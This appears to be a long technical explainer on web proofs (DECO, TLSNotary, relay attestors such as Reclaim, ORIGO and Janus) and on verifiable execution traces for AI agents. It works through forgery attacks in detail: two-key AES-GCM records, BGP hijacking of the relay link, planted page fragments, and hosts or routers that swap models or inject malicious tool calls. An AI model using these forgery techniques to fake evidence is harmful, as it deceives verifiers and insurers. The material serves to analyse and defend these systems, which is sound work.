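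With AES-GCM, someone who knows a record's key can find another key that decrypts the same record to a different text, with a valid tag. The farmer could leave his encrypted response unchanged and still claim that it reads "62 mm". To prevent this, DECO also makes the client commit to its share of the key before it receives the agent's share.

A session with several requests gives the client another chance to forge data, because it may need to check one answer before it sends the next request, while the tag key is still split. If the agent helped compute the tag for any record the client submitted, the client could get a valid tag for a forged one. To prevent this, the client first commits to the tag it received. The client and the agent then compute the correct tag together, and the agent aborts if the two tags differ.

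The agent learns the name of the site, the template and whether the claim holds, but not the password or the rest of the page. This solves the problem that a committee of reporters had with Alice's bank account. A smart contract cannot take part in 2PC, but an oracle node can act as verifier on its behalf. Alice does not have to trust the node, because her privacy is protected even if every node is dishonest. The contract's users do have to trust the node to report the result correctly.

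### Proving part of a page

The farmer could finish by giving the agent the encryption key, but that would disclose the whole session, including his password. DECO instead lets him reveal only a chosen passage, or black out a passage and reveal the rest.

Proving in zero knowledge that every 16-byte block of a record was encrypted correctly is impractical, because a full record and its tag have 1,027 blocks. With a separate tag key, the client can reveal the full text and prove only the encryption of the tag, which fills three blocks. The agent has the tag key by then and can check the text against the tag itself. AES-GCM allows finer selection, since the client can open a single block with a proof that covers three encryptions and one hash.

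The client can also keep the figure hidden and prove a statement about it. For the insurance claim, it would prove that the committed response contains a rainfall figure greater than 50 mm. The agent would learn that the figure is above 50 mm, but not whether it is 51 mm or 90 mm. Alice could prove that her score exceeds 750 in the same way.

A genuine fragment can still mislead. Suppose the weather site sends this:

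```
{"town": "Ashby",
 "today": {"rain_mm": 12},
 "record": {"rain_mm": 62}}
```

The farmer could open only the last "rain_mm": 62. The site sent those characters in that session, in response to the right request, but they describe the wettest day on record. Zhang and colleagues give a worse case, in which the user plants the fragment. Bob, who has less than $1,000 in the bank, sends customer service a message containing the text "balance": $5000. He then views his messages in the same session and opens that fragment as proof of his balance.

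DECO's defence is a property called context integrity. Formats such as JSON and HTML arrange a page as a tree, and the verifier specifies which path through the tree the fragment must lie on. Here the path goes through "today" to "rain_mm". Parsing a long page in zero knowledge to prove a fragment's position would take a lot of computation, so the client parses the page privately and cuts out a short piece. It then proves that the piece occurs in the committed response and has the right form.

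This shortcut is sound only if the piece could not have come from anywhere else on the page. Including the field name is enough if that name occurs only once, but "rain_mm" occurs twice above, so the piece would have to include "today" as well. The verifier must also be able to distinguish the site's own data from text written by users. JSON helps because it puts a backslash before any quotation mark inside a message, so Bob's planted text would not match. The verifier has to know all this about each site in advance, and a redesign that added a second field with the same name could make an old check unsafe without anyone noticing.

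### What DECO cost

Zhang and colleagues ran the prover and verifier on two rented Amazon machines, each with eight processor cores. In one test, the machines were in the same region, and a round trip between them took about a millisecond. In the other, they were in Ohio and Oregon, and the round trip took 67 milliseconds.

| Step during the session | Same region | Ohio and Oregon |
|---|---|---|
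| Three-party handshake | 0.37 s | 2.85 s |
| Tag for a request, separate keys | 0.13 s | 2.52 s |
| 256-byte request, AES-GCM | 0.04 s | 1.21 s |
| 2 KB request, AES-GCM | 0.20 s | 9.09 s |

Distance accounts for most of the difference because 2PC needs many rounds of messages. The times exclude preparation that the machines can do before they contact the site, which took another 10 seconds for the long-distance handshake. The team implemented the handshake only for TLS 1.2, but they sketched a version for TLS 1.3 and expected similar speeds.

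They also built three applications. The first lets two traders bet on whether a stock will reach a certain price. Their smart contract stores commitments to the stock, the price and the date, so nobody else can read the terms. The winner fetches the price with an oracle as verifier and proves that it settles the bet. The oracle signs the result without learning which stock it was. The second application lets a student prove that she is over 18 from her record on a university website, without giving her name or date of birth. The third lets a shopper prove that a store showed her a price above some threshold while hiding her name and address, as evidence that the store charges some customers more than others.

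Generating the zero-knowledge proof took 13 seconds for the stock bet, nearly as long for the shopper's claim, and under 4 seconds for the proof of age. Checking a proof took at most 0.05 seconds. In total, the bet took about 14 seconds within a region and 19 between Ohio and Oregon. Town Crier ran a similar application inside a TEE in about 0.6 seconds. A farmer who makes a claim only a few times a year can easily wait 19 seconds to avoid having to trust a chip.

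DECO also carries legal risk because it exports provable data from a website without the site's permission or knowledge. Zhang and colleagues wrote that American courts were moving away from treating a breach of a site's terms as a crime, but that users and oracles could still face civil penalties. An oracle can see which sites its users visit, so it can refuse those that would get it into legal trouble.

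### Cheaper circuits and a hidden server

DECO's two-party computation had to withstand a party that breaks the rules during the calculation. In an ordinary garbled circuit, the party that builds the circuit can secretly build a different one, for example one that outputs part of the other side's key. Xie, Yang and colleagues pointed out in *Lightweight Authentication of Web Data via Garble-Then-Prove* (2023) that protecting every circuit against this adds a lot of computation and traffic. Their method, garble-then-prove, uses ordinary circuits during the session. Afterwards, a party must prove that the calculation was honest for its session to be accepted.

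In *DiStefano*, Celi, Davidson and colleagues (2025) warn that using more efficient but weaker circuits can open the way to attacks if the rest of the protocol doesn't compensate. They also object that garble-then-prove targeted only TLS 1.2, when 63% of secure traffic used TLS 1.3 and less than 9% used TLS 1.2. They add that some of DECO's cryptographic components have since turned out to be insecure, and that its security proof covers only TLS 1.2.

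DiStefano is built for TLS 1.3, where the site encrypts its certificate. The keys that protect this part of the handshake are independent of the keys that will protect the page, so the verifier can give its share of the handshake keys to the client early, and the client can read the certificate alone. The verifier, which never sees the certificate, draws up a list of acceptable sites, and the client proves in zero knowledge that one of them signed the handshake. The steps that must run while the site is waiting took less than a second and used at most 80 KiB of traffic.

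*Ticket to Hide* (Little, Roche and Varia, March 2026) builds on garble-then-prove to address the same problem. Its protocol handled a list of 100 servers in under 3 seconds over a long-distance network, 3.5 times as long as an ordinary TLS 1.3 exchange. It is also the first design of this kind to work with post-quantum key agreement and certificates, which should resist attack by a quantum computer. In a talk of the same name, Little says new features of TLS 1.3 let the protocol avoid much of the heavy 2PC and zero-knowledge computation.

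The protocol hides which server on a public list the client is using. The verifier still knows the list and that the client reached a server on it. The login still identifies the user to the server. The passage that the client opens may also reveal which server it came from, if it mentions the bank's name or uses a layout that only one bank has.

The value of hiding the source depends on the claim. Alice's landlord may accept a score from any of 100 lenders and doesn't need to know which one she uses. But he then has to trust all 100, because a proof from the most careless lender looks the same as one from the best. The rainfall policy names a single weather site, so the insurer would gain nothing from hiding it.

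### TLSNotary after 2022

DECO also led to the revival of TLSNotary. DECO's ideas interested a team at the Ethereum Foundation, and in 2022 a developer known as Sinu joined TLSNotary's founder, Dan Smidt, with a grant from that team. They rewrote the software from scratch in Rust, for TLS 1.2, with the prover and verifier acting as one client. As in DECO, the two add their points and convert the result into shares. In the version that Kalka and Kirejczyk reviewed in September 2024, they run the conversion twice with their roles exchanged and check that the results match.

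That version has each party garble the same calculation and evaluate the other's circuit, because a falsified circuit can give a different answer. The parties compare answers only after the connection to the site has closed. The notary then discloses its key share and the random values behind its circuits, and the client rebuilds the circuits to check them. The notary's key share is worthless once the session is over, but Alice's password still works, so the client never discloses its own inputs.

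The labels in the notary's circuits also serve as a commitment to the page. For each bit of the page, the notary has two random labels, one for 0 and one for 1, and the client learns only the label for the bit's actual value. The client hashes its labels and sends the hash before the notary discloses anything. To claim afterwards that the site reported 62 mm instead of 12 mm, the farmer would have to replace three labels with ones he never received, because computers store the digits 1 and 6 as 00110001 and 00110110, which differ in three bits.

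The notary signs a short header that contains the client's commitments to the page and to the data that identify the site. The notary does not learn the page's contents or which site sent them. Later the client reveals the site's identity and the parts of the page it chooses to show, and a verifier checks them against the signed header.

In 2025, TLSNotary's documentation put the prover's upload at about 39 MB for a 1 KB request and a 100 KB response. The developers have since reduced the overhead. A January 2026 release ran 8% to 16% faster than the one before, and provers willing to reveal a whole response can use a shortcut that makes its size almost irrelevant. Peer, a prominent user of web proofs that exchanges bank money and cryptocurrency, nevertheless moved its payment checks to a TEE in Amazon's cloud. By its own account, this cut the wait from about 30 seconds to less than one.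 TLSNotary's developers, who say they are not neutral, called the move defensible for some applications but said it makes users' privacy depend on a chip and its maker.

TLSNotary still lacks support for TLS 1.3, which Kalka and Kirejczyk expected in 2024. In May 2026 the *TLSNotary* roadmap listed the work as paused and a production-ready version 1.0 as planned for the second half of the year. Beta 1 came out on 14 November, according to TLSNotary's list of posts, with general availability still to come. The protocol works with any site that still accepts TLS 1.2, and many sites accept both versions. But websites have disrupted the project once before by dropping an old version of TLS, and this could happen again.

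### Taking part, or trusting someone who did

A verifier that takes part in the session is convinced directly, because it knows it withheld its share of the key until the farmer had committed. Like the auditor in the 2013 protocol, it cannot convince anyone else. It must also be online during the session and exchange tens of megabytes for every claim.

With a notary's signature, later verifiers don't have to take part in the session, but Kalka and Kirejczyk stress that they must trust the notary absolutely. Although anyone can check the signature, it is only as reliable as the notary. The name zkTLS encourages people to think otherwise. In June 2026 TLSNotary's developers devoted a post to the common misconception that a web proof is a self-contained zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check without trusting anybody.

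If the notary and the farmer collude, they can forge any page from any site they can reach. As in 2013, the notary only has to release its share of the key too early and sign what the farmer writes. If they first opened a real connection to the weather site, its certificate and its signature on the handshake are genuine, so inspecting them won't reveal the forgery. The notary can even sign commitments to a page the two of them made up without starting from a real response, and if the signed statement includes a date, it can choose the date as well. A zero-knowledge proof that the figure exceeds 50 would be valid, but only for the invented page.

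A notary can also act without a colluding client, by playing the client's part itself and producing a statement about an account that never existed. Switching to TLSNotary's newer mode, in which the verifier relays the traffic, does not solve the problem. The project's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) acknowledges that a verifier who colludes with the prover can vouch for fabricated sessions in that mode as well as in the joint computation.

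A user and notary who collude still cannot deceive a verifier who took part in the session directly, or forge a different notary's signature. A dishonest notary cannot read an honest user's page, because the keys stay split until the session is over.

How far a signed session can be trusted therefore depends on who the notary is and what it stands to gain. If the insurer acts as notary and signs a session that shows 62 mm, a regulator can safely believe it, because the insurer is very unlikely to invent evidence against itself. The same insurer's signature on a page that shows 12 mm is much weaker evidence. For a smart contract, Zhang and colleagues suggest asking several oracles and requiring a majority to agree. To cheat, the farmer would then have to bribe more than half of them. However, even an honest farmer would have to log in and run the whole protocol again for each oracle, and the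 site might update its figure between runs.

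## Letting the verifier relay the connection, 2023 to 2026

In the joint computation, the farmer cannot forge a response because he lacks part of the key until he has committed to what he received. A simpler design gives him the whole key from the start. The insurer's agent relays the connection between the farmer's client and the weather site, so it receives each encrypted response before he does and keeps a copy. The farmer can still encrypt a false reading of "62 mm", but he cannot replace the agent's copy.

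DECO describes a relay in an appendix but keeps the three-party handshake. The company Reclaim Protocol dropped all the joint steps and built a product on the result, which Malolan (2023) explained to its users in *Proof of Provenance*. Luo and colleagues later published the first formal security analysis of this pure relay. They thank two people from Reclaim for discussions, but they report an attack as well as a defence.

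### A copy that the farmer cannot replace

In the rainfall example, the relay works like this:

1. The farmer's client and the weather site complete an ordinary TLS handshake, with the agent passing the messages back and forth.
2. The client logs in and asks for the day's figure. The agent forwards the encrypted request, which it cannot read.
3. The site's encrypted response reaches the agent, which stores a copy and forwards the original.
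4. The client gives the agent the key to the site's records. The agent decrypts its copy and reads "12 mm".

TLS uses a separate key for each direction, so the key from step 4 does not reveal the farmer's password. But the agent could use that key to read later responses, so the client then switches to new keys, which TLS 1.3 allows, or opens a new connection. If the farmer wants to hide part of the page, he keeps the key secret and gives the agent a zero-knowledge proof about the text inside the agent's copy.

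Reclaim's relay, which it calls an attestor, signs the encrypted response. The user can later show the response and the key to others, who must trust the attestor as they would a notary.

A relay works with TLS 1.2 and 1.3, and browsers already support relays. It also adds little delay. In *ORIGO*, Ernstberger, Lauinger and colleagues (2025) sent requests to PayPal from six cities through a relay in Munich. Each took between 1.06 and 1.63 seconds, 1.2 to 3.5 times as long as a direct request.

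### The link between the relay and the website

The agent's copy is good evidence only if it came from the weather site. Luo and colleagues therefore assume that the relay is connected to the server and that nobody, including the client, can alter the traffic between them.

A farmer who could tamper with that link could forge the site's response without breaking any encryption. He would first complete a genuine handshake through the agent, which gives him the session keys. He would then divert the traffic between the agent and the site to his own machine, for example by BGP hijacking, which means announcing false routes to the networks that make up the internet. His machine could encrypt "62 mm" with the site's key and send it to the agent, which would store it as the site's response. Knowing the site's certificate in advance would not help the agent, because the handshake was real and the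 site signs nothing after it.

Few farmers could do this, since they would need to control part of a network they don't normally have access to, at the right moment. To make it harder still, Ernstberger and colleagues suggest picking the relay at random from a large pool, so that the client can't prepare an attack on a particular link. The relay could also accept only domains on a fixed list and use DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the records that translate domain names into network addresses. DNSSEC protects only the lookup, so the relay would also need to watch for false routes.

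The relay must also identify the site it has reached. In TLS 1.3 the certificate is encrypted, so a relay that only forwards messages must rely on its own address lookup. According to Reclaim Protocol, Reclaim also makes users reveal the domain and path in their request, so that a response from a lookalike site cannot pass for one from the real site.

### One record with two readings

Even with a safe link, the farmer might give the agent a false key. In step 4 the agent checks that the key decrypts its copy without an error, but doesn't check that the key came from the handshake. DECO prevents false keys by making the client commit to its key share.

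AES-GCM and ChaCha20-Poly1305, which protect over 99% of TLS traffic, both XOR the text with a stream of key bits, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. Another key produces another stream, so the same encrypted byte can stand for two different characters:

| | First key | Second key |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted byte | 01010101 | 01010101 |
| Key stream | 01100100 | 01100011 |
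| Decrypted byte | 00110001, the digit 1 | 00110110, the digit 6 |

The tag check normally fails under a wrong key, but someone who knows two keys can construct a record with a tag that is valid under both. Cryptographers call a cipher key-committing if this is infeasible, and neither of the two TLS ciphers is key-committing.

Luo and colleagues show that this can do harm even though the website constructs the record, because a client could get the website to construct the one he wants. In their example, a bank customer with a balance of 10 produces a proof that it is 1,000. This assumes that the bank writes every balance with four digits, because encryption does not change the length of a text.

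1. The customer completes the handshake through the relay and learns the genuine key, K.
2. He looks for a second key, K′, and a record that decrypts to 0010 under K and to 1000 under K′.
3. Over a separate connection, he moves money until his balance is 10.
4. He requests his balance through the relay. The bank encrypts 0010 with K, which produces exactly the record he planned, and the relay stores it.
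5. He gives the relay K′. The relay decrypts its copy without an error and reads 1000.

The attack is difficult because the customer can't start the search until the handshake has given him K, and he must finish while the connection is still open. He must also predict every byte of the bank's response and control enough of it to make both tags valid. Luo and colleagues prove that some server is vulnerable to the attack, but they don't show that any particular bank is. They cite a related attack on Facebook Messenger, where users had much more control over the stored data.

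They also prove the converse, that with a key-committing cipher the relay would be secure without any check on the key's origin, provided the link is safe. TLS does not use such a cipher, so something else must rule out the second reading.

### How the HTTP header prevents a second reading

A website's response normally starts with lines like these:

```
HTTP/1.1 200 OK
Date: Sat, 05 Dec 2026 09:30:00 GMT
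```

To pass as a response, a false reading would also have to begin with a valid status line and a plausible date. Luo and colleagues count 63 possible status codes. If the relay accepts any of the 3,600 times within an hour, the opening can take only 63 × 3,600 = 226,800 forms. A wrong key turns the start of the record into random-looking bytes, which are extremely unlikely to match any of them.

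The forger could try many keys, so the proof adds up his chances over everything he might choose. Let q be the number of times he runs the cipher, S the number of possible openings and L their length in bits. He can form about q²/2 pairs of keys. For each pair he can choose two nonces of 96 bits (the nonce is the number N that goes into the encryption of each record) and two openings. The probability that any one combination fits is about 2^−L, so his overall chance is at most about

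(q²/2) × 2^192 × S² × 2^−L.

Luo and colleagues use an opening of 56 bytes, or 448 bits, and get a bound of about 2^−221 × q². Elsewhere they give the length as 54 bytes, which matches the two lines above when line breaks are counted. That length gives a bound of about 2^−205 × q². The difference has no practical importance, because even with 54 bytes, a forger who ran the cipher 2^80 times, an enormous effort, would have a chance of at most 2^−45, or about one in 35 trillion.

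The result depends on the relay checking the header and on the site sending the date near the top, as the HTTP standard recommends and the popular servers Apache and Nginx do. If a site uses a different order, the relay's operator has to work out which opening to expect.

### Data that the client cannot change

Some programs use TLS without HTTP and send no such header. The bank attack would work there in principle, but the client would also have to change the server's data to suit the key during the session. A person can change an account balance by moving money between accounts, but cannot change a date of birth.

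For fixed data, the forger has to find a second key for a record that he did not plan. Luo and colleagues call a cipher context-unforgeable if this is infeasible, and here the two TLS ciphers differ. For a one-block message, AES-GCM computes the tag as

T = E_K(N) + C × H² + len × H,

where E_K is AES encryption with key K, C is the encrypted block, H is E_K(0) and len encodes the message's length. The addition and multiplication follow special rules for 128-bit blocks. The forger picks any other key and solves the equation for the encrypted nonce. AES is reversible, so he can then decrypt the nonce itself. GCM requires the last 32 bits of that block to have a fixed value, which happens by chance about once in 4.3 billion keys. His chance of success after q cipher operations is about q/2^33, so an ordinary computer could do it.

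The forger cannot run ChaCha20 backwards this way, so he can only guess, and he succeeds with probability at most q/2^128. A relay that handles traffic without HTTP headers could therefore require ChaCha20-Poly1305.

The attack on AES-GCM finds a second valid decryption but does not let the forger choose the resulting text. A random key normally produces gibberish, so the attack is most dangerous when a verifier accepts almost any text. A verifier that expects a date of birth in a fixed format would reject nearly all of these decryptions.

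### Proving where the key came from

The client could instead prove that its key came from the recorded handshake, which would rule out a second key whatever the response looked like. In ORIGO, the client reveals the secret that protects the server's part of the handshake, and the relay uses it to decrypt the certificate and check the server's signature. This secret does not expose the keys for the page. The client then proves in zero knowledge that the key for the response follows from the same handshake.

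In ORIGO, the client and the relay exchange only 2.4 kB for the proof, regardless of the page's length. The proof took about 1.5 seconds on a fast rented machine and nearly 10 on a slower one, after the client had obtained about 112 MB of data for making proofs. ORIGO still assumes that the link between the relay and the website is safe.

Luo and colleagues show that HTTPS users can usually skip this proof. They estimate that not having to secure the key saves about 90% of the running time if the client shows the whole response, and about 60% if it has to prove something about a hidden response. They based this comparison on timings from earlier papers instead of running a system of their own, because most of the software was not public. In the ORIGO timings, for example, the key accounted for 1.08 of the 1.69 seconds of proving.

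A design by Lauinger, Ernstberger and colleagues, in *Janus*, also from 2025, protects against a hijacked link as well. The verifier relays the traffic, but it also keeps a share of the key, as in DECO. In the TLS 1.3 version:

1. The client and the verifier carry out the handshake together. They jointly compute the secret that protects the server's part of it and check that secret against the server's "Finished" message.
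2. They encrypt the request together, and the verifier stores the encrypted response.
3. The verifier releases its share of the key, and the client decrypts the response.
4. The client proves that a single shared secret leads both to the handshake secret from step 1 and to the key stream that decrypts the stored response.

A second key fails in step 4 because it is not derived from the handshake. Diverting the link does not help either, because the client cannot encrypt a false response until step 3, when the verifier already has its copy.

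By step 3 the verifier has no secrets left to protect, and Janus uses this to make the proof more efficient. The verifier builds the proof's calculation as a garbled circuit, and the client runs it and commits to the result. The verifier then reveals how it built the circuit. The client checks that the circuit was built correctly before disclosing the result, so a verifier that tampered with the circuit learns nothing.

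Lauinger and colleagues compared the designs on a laptop with a simulated long-distance connection:

| Time in seconds | ORIGO, 32 bytes, private | Janus, 2.2 kB, public | Janus, 2.2 kB, private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 58.6 | 26.4 | 35.1 |
| Handshake, request and response | 1.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Final proof | 1.4 | 0.6 | 2.3 |

In the private tests, Janus took about twice as long as ORIGO once the session began, but it handled far more data and did not require a trusted link. Preparation used hundreds of megabytes of traffic in all three cases.

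The paper's main figures for TLS 1.3 are 0.58 seconds for 8 kB of public data and 6.7 seconds for 8 kB of private data, but these seem to cover only the final proof. In the same paper, a public session with 2.2 kB took about two seconds on a local network, not counting preparation.

### Testing Reclaim's answers

Reclaim has published several replies to the two-key objection. Reclaim Protocol's *Infeasibility of Fake Key Reveal attacks* argues first that the user controls neither the encrypted response nor the genuine key. The bank example shows that this is not enough, because the user learns the genuine key after the handshake and can influence the response if he can change his data at the website. The argument is stronger for data he can't easily change, such as a date of birth.

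The second argument is that the attacks have to pass a tag check, which Reclaim doesn't perform. But omitting the check makes forgery easier, because the forger then needs a key that produces only the right text, rather than both the right text and the right tag. The missing check does not undermine the HTTPS result, because that proof counts matching openings and doesn't use the tag.

Reclaim also applied the theorem to its own system. Its blog post on the paper by Luo and colleagues assumes that the attestor accepts only status code 200 and dates within a ten-minute window, which leaves 600 possible openings. For requests, it counts 41 characters that the attestor knows in advance. The formula then gives these bounds:

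| Text that the attestor can check | Length | Possible values | Forger's chance is at most about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response header, general case | 54 bytes | 226,800 | 2^−205 × q² |
| Response header, Reclaim's figures | 56 bytes | 600 | 2^−238 × q² |
| Request, Reclaim's figures | 41 bytes | 1 | 2^−137 × q² |
| Text around the claimed data | 16 bytes | 1 | 2^63 × q² |

The first three bounds are reassuring, although the one for requests stops being useful at about 2^68 cipher operations. All three depend on the assumption that one key decrypts both the known text and the data the user wants to prove.

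That assumption is doubtful for Reclaim. In *Unpacking a Theoretical Attack on Reclaim Protocol*, Kutsenok (2025) explains that Reclaim proves each encrypted block separately and acknowledges that a user could create a valid proof for one block with a different key. A forger could then decrypt the header with the genuine key and the balance with a false one, so a correct header would not guarantee a genuine balance. Kutsenok relies instead on a rule that users must reveal at least 16 bytes around the claimed data, which the attestor compares with the expected text.

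The theorem gives no assurance for 16 bytes, because a probability bound greater than 1 rules nothing out. This does not prove that the system is insecure, but the rule's security must be estimated separately. Kutsenok calculates that trying all 2^256 AES keys would take 3 × 10^48 years at 10^21 attempts per second. But the forger only needs a key that produces the right 16 bytes. A random key does so with probability 2^−128, so he would need about 2^128 attempts. At the same speed, that would take about 11 billion years, which is far less than Kutsenok's figure but still infeasible.

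The estimate could fail in two ways. If the 16 bytes fall across two blocks with separate proofs, the forger could match each half on its own in only about 2^64 attempts per half. The estimate also assumes the nonce is fixed. Ernstberger and colleagues point out that TLS 1.3 never sends the nonce with the record, so a client may be able to supply a false one. With AES, the forger could then work backwards from the desired text, as in the attack on fixed data, and match a whole block in only about 2^32 attempts. ChaCha20, which Reclaim also uses, does not allow this. The attestor could prevent both attacks by requiring proof that a single key and nonce decrypt the header and the data together.

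A deployed relay also has risks outside its cryptography. The security firm Zellic audited Reclaim's code, and its *Claim spoofing via improper node HTTP parsing* describes a critical flaw. The attestor and the website could interpret the same request differently, and the attestor then checked two combined responses as if they were one, which let a user make false claims. Zellic's *Spoofing risk via insecure contains/RegEx checks* warns that the attestor only checks whether a page contains certain text, so users could also make false claims by planting that text in their own profiles, as Bob did in his messages to the bank.

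Reclaim has since added trusted hardware. Reclaim Protocol's *Our guarantee* advertises remote attestation to show that its published code produced each verification. This would help against an operator who secretly changes the program, but not against a mistake in the published code.

### Choosing between a relay and the joint computation

The theorem assumes a safe link between the relay and the website, which is where the two designs differ most. Reclaim nonetheless declared the debate between them over in its post on the theorem. Allen and colleagues recommend the joint computation for high-stakes uses because it does not depend on that link being safe.

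A relay is probably enough for the rainfall policy. The insurer can run it in its own data centre, and a farmer with a $10,000 claim is unlikely to hijack an internet route. The insurer should check the header and the figure under the same key and nonce, or require a proof of the key's origin. Alice's landlord could check her credit score the same way.

The joint computation is worth the overhead when one false statement could release millions of dollars, as with an oracle that serves many smart contracts. It is also safer when the client might control part of the relay's network, for instance if the client is an internet provider or the relay runs in the client's building. A pure relay is a poor choice for a protocol without predictable headers unless the client also proves where its key came from.

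The choice between a relay and the joint computation sometimes depends on the website. Lauinger and colleagues warn that a site may block a relay when it notices many sessions from the same network address. In the joint computation, the client can connect from its own address instead. According to Allen and colleagues, the web-proof service zkPass uses a relay by default and switches to the joint computation for servers that don't support one.

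Agents that send their calls through a shared routing layer already have an intermediary that could act as the relay. *TrustedARI* finds that existing relay designs do not quite fit this role, because the router has to use information about the service and bill for usage during the call, and relays that only forward encrypted traffic support neither.

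## Proving what an agent asked and received, 2025 to 2026

In the rainfall example, the insurer can also have a reason to cheat, since it keeps the money if it refuses the claim. Suppose the policy pays above 50 mm of rain and the weather site reports 62 mm. The insurer's agent is a short program that sends requests to a language model at one company and to the weather site at another. The insurer runs this program on its own machine and tells the farmer that the agent found 12 mm of rain and refused the claim.

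The insurer is the agent's host, meaning it controls the computer the agent runs on, and the farmer cannot see what happened there. The insurer could have changed the figure from 62 to 12 before the model received it, used a cheaper model than the one it advertises, or written the refusal itself without calling any model. The agent's log cannot rule these out. *Notarized Agents* (2026) points out that an operator with the wrong incentives can rewrite the log before anyone else reads it.

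Some companies that sit between agents and models already swap models, alter responses or misuse credentials. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, and found that many of them substituted other models. One service's "GPT-5" gave answers that matched the patterns of GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a survey of 428 routers, which forward agents' requests to model providers. Nine of them inserted malicious tool calls into responses, and 18 misused credentials. A host has even more control than a router because it also runs the agent's program.

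### An identity document and a trace

Verifiable Execution Traces (VET) is a framework from December 2025 for proving that an output came from a particular agent, even if the host is dishonest. *Proofs of Autonomy*, an earlier paper by three of VET's designers, Grigor, Schroeder de Witt and Martinovic, proposed tying each of an agent's actions to a fixed description of the agent.

VET divides an agent into a core, which is the language model, and a set of tools. At each step, the core takes the history so far and returns text and a list of tool calls. Each tool takes an input and returns a result. The execution trace records all these inputs and outputs. A message counts as authentic if it appears in a valid trace, either as text for a reader or as the input to a tool, such as a payment order.

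The description of the agent is called the Agent Identity Document. A shortened one for the insurer's agent could look like this:

```
{"agent_name": "RainClaims",
 "core": {
   "model": "model-x-2026",
   "endpoint": "api.model.example/messages",
   "injection_algorithm": "sha256:8af...",
   "parsing_algorithm": "sha256:e34...",
   "verification": {"notary_public_key": "047b..."}},
 "tools": [{
   "name": "Rainfall",
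   "endpoint": "weather.example/rain",
   "injection_algorithm": "sha256:bad...",
   "parsing_algorithm": "sha256:b93...",
   "verification": {"notary_public_key": "047b..."}}]}
```

The injection algorithm is the code that turns the agent's text into a web request, and the parsing algorithm extracts the answer from the response. The document contains a hash of each algorithm. The agent's identifier is a hash of the whole document, so the insurer cannot change the model, the weather site or the notary without changing the identifier.

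The farmer and the insurer could write the identifier into the policy. The farmer should read the document and the code first, because the hash would reveal any later change to them but does not show that they are fair. The insurer could have named a notary that it controls, or written code that adds "refuse if in doubt" to every request.

The rainfall claim takes three exchanges:

1. The program sends the claim to the model, which asks for the day's rainfall in Ashby.
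2. The program requests the figure from the weather site and receives 62 mm.
3. The program sends the model the whole conversation so far, including the figure. The model replies that the insurer should pay.

If the agent uses web proofs, a notary takes part in each connection and signs a commitment to the data. The verifier checks the three signatures, rebuilds the requests with the code named in the identity document, and compares them with what the program sent. Each kind of cheating then leads to a different mismatch:

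| What the insurer does | What the verifier finds |
|---|---|
| Uses a cheaper model | The first request names a model that is not in the identity document |
| Looks up a drier town | The second request is not the one the model asked for |
| Changes 62 to 12 | The third request does not match the weather site's response |
| Writes the refusal itself | The refusal is not in the model's last response |

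The insurer may want to hide parts of a request, such as its password for the model service or a prompt it considers a trade secret. VET allows this if the underlying proof does. But a hidden passage could contain an instruction to refuse the claim. To rule that out, the insurer would also have to prove that the hidden text matches a prompt it fixed in advance.

### One weak proof is enough

VET lets each component use a different kind of proof. Its composition theorem states when the combination is secure. Each proof system must be complete, which means that the verifier always accepts an honest run. It must also be sound against some class of attackers, which means that they have only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. The combined scheme is then complete, and sound against the attackers that belong to every one of these classes:

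Adv(agent) = Adv(core) ∩ Adv(tool 1) ∩ Adv(tool 2) ∩ …

If the verifier accepts a false output even though the trace is consistent, someone must have forged at least one of the component proofs. If an attacker can forge each of a trace's n proofs with probability at most ε, the chance of forging any of them is at most nε, which is still negligible for a trace of limited length.

Combining proofs does not make them stronger, because the assumptions behind every proof must hold. Suppose the insurer uses a notary for the model and a trusted execution environment (TEE) for the weather site. The farmer is protected only if the insurer can neither collude with the notary nor extract keys from the chip. If it can extract the keys, it can invent a reading of 12 mm, send it to the model, and obtain a genuine proof that the model refused the claim.

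The theorem also depends on what each component proof establishes. VET treats a tool as a mathematical function, r = tool(x), which always returns the same result for the same input. But the answer to a request for "today's rainfall" changes from day to day, so a proof from a dry day last month fits the definition as well as one from this morning.

The designers compared several kinds of proof and estimated how long each takes relative to a call without one:

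| Kind of proof | Relative time | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| TEE that relays a call | About 1× | Remote services, if the TEE may see the content |
| TEE that runs the model or tool | 1–1.3× | Software on the host's own machine |
| Several machines that repeat the work | One run per machine | Small programs that always give the same result |
| Zero-knowledge proof of the computation | 100–10,000× | Very small models and tools |
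| Web proof | 2–5× | Remote services whose content must stay private |

If another company runs the model, the host can use the first and last of these without that company's help. The others prove that a computation ran correctly, so that company would have to produce the proof.

### The cost of a long conversation

The VET paper measured both kinds of proof on a Google Cloud machine with four virtual processors and 16 GB of memory. The web proofs used TLSNotary with three notaries. A public notary accepted up to 4 KB of outgoing and 16 KB of incoming data per session, while two self-hosted notaries, one of them inside a TEE, accepted 64 KB in each direction. All three were nearby, with round trips of 4 to 10 milliseconds. Each test used a 500-byte request and a 1 KB response, together equal to a few short paragraphs of text.

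| Model | Direct call | TEE relay | Web proof, 1st round | Web proof, 32nd round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 2.29 s | 3.30 s (1.5×) | 7.30 s (3.4×) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s | 2.46 s (1.4×) | 6.61 s (3.7×) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 4.68 s | 5.34 s (1.2×) | 8.86 s (1.9×) |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s | 1.33 s (1.8×) | 5.94 s (7.9×) |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.06 s | 1.59 s (1.8×) | 6.03 s (6.7×) |

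The designers report an overhead of about 1% to 20% for a TEE relay and about 15% to 80% for the first message with a web proof. The first-message times seem to exclude preparing the first connection, which took about 1.5 seconds. In a separate test that appears to include this step, a single call to Mistral 8B took 2.93 seconds, more than three times as long as a direct call.

Web proofs get slower because a conversation with a model gets longer. The model service does not remember earlier messages, so the agent sends the whole conversation again with each request. If every round adds 500 bytes from the agent and 1,000 from the model, the request in round n contains

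500n + 1,000(n − 1) bytes,

not counting the headers. The first request is 500 bytes long, and the 32nd is 47,000. The public notary's limit of 4 KB would stop this conversation after three rounds.

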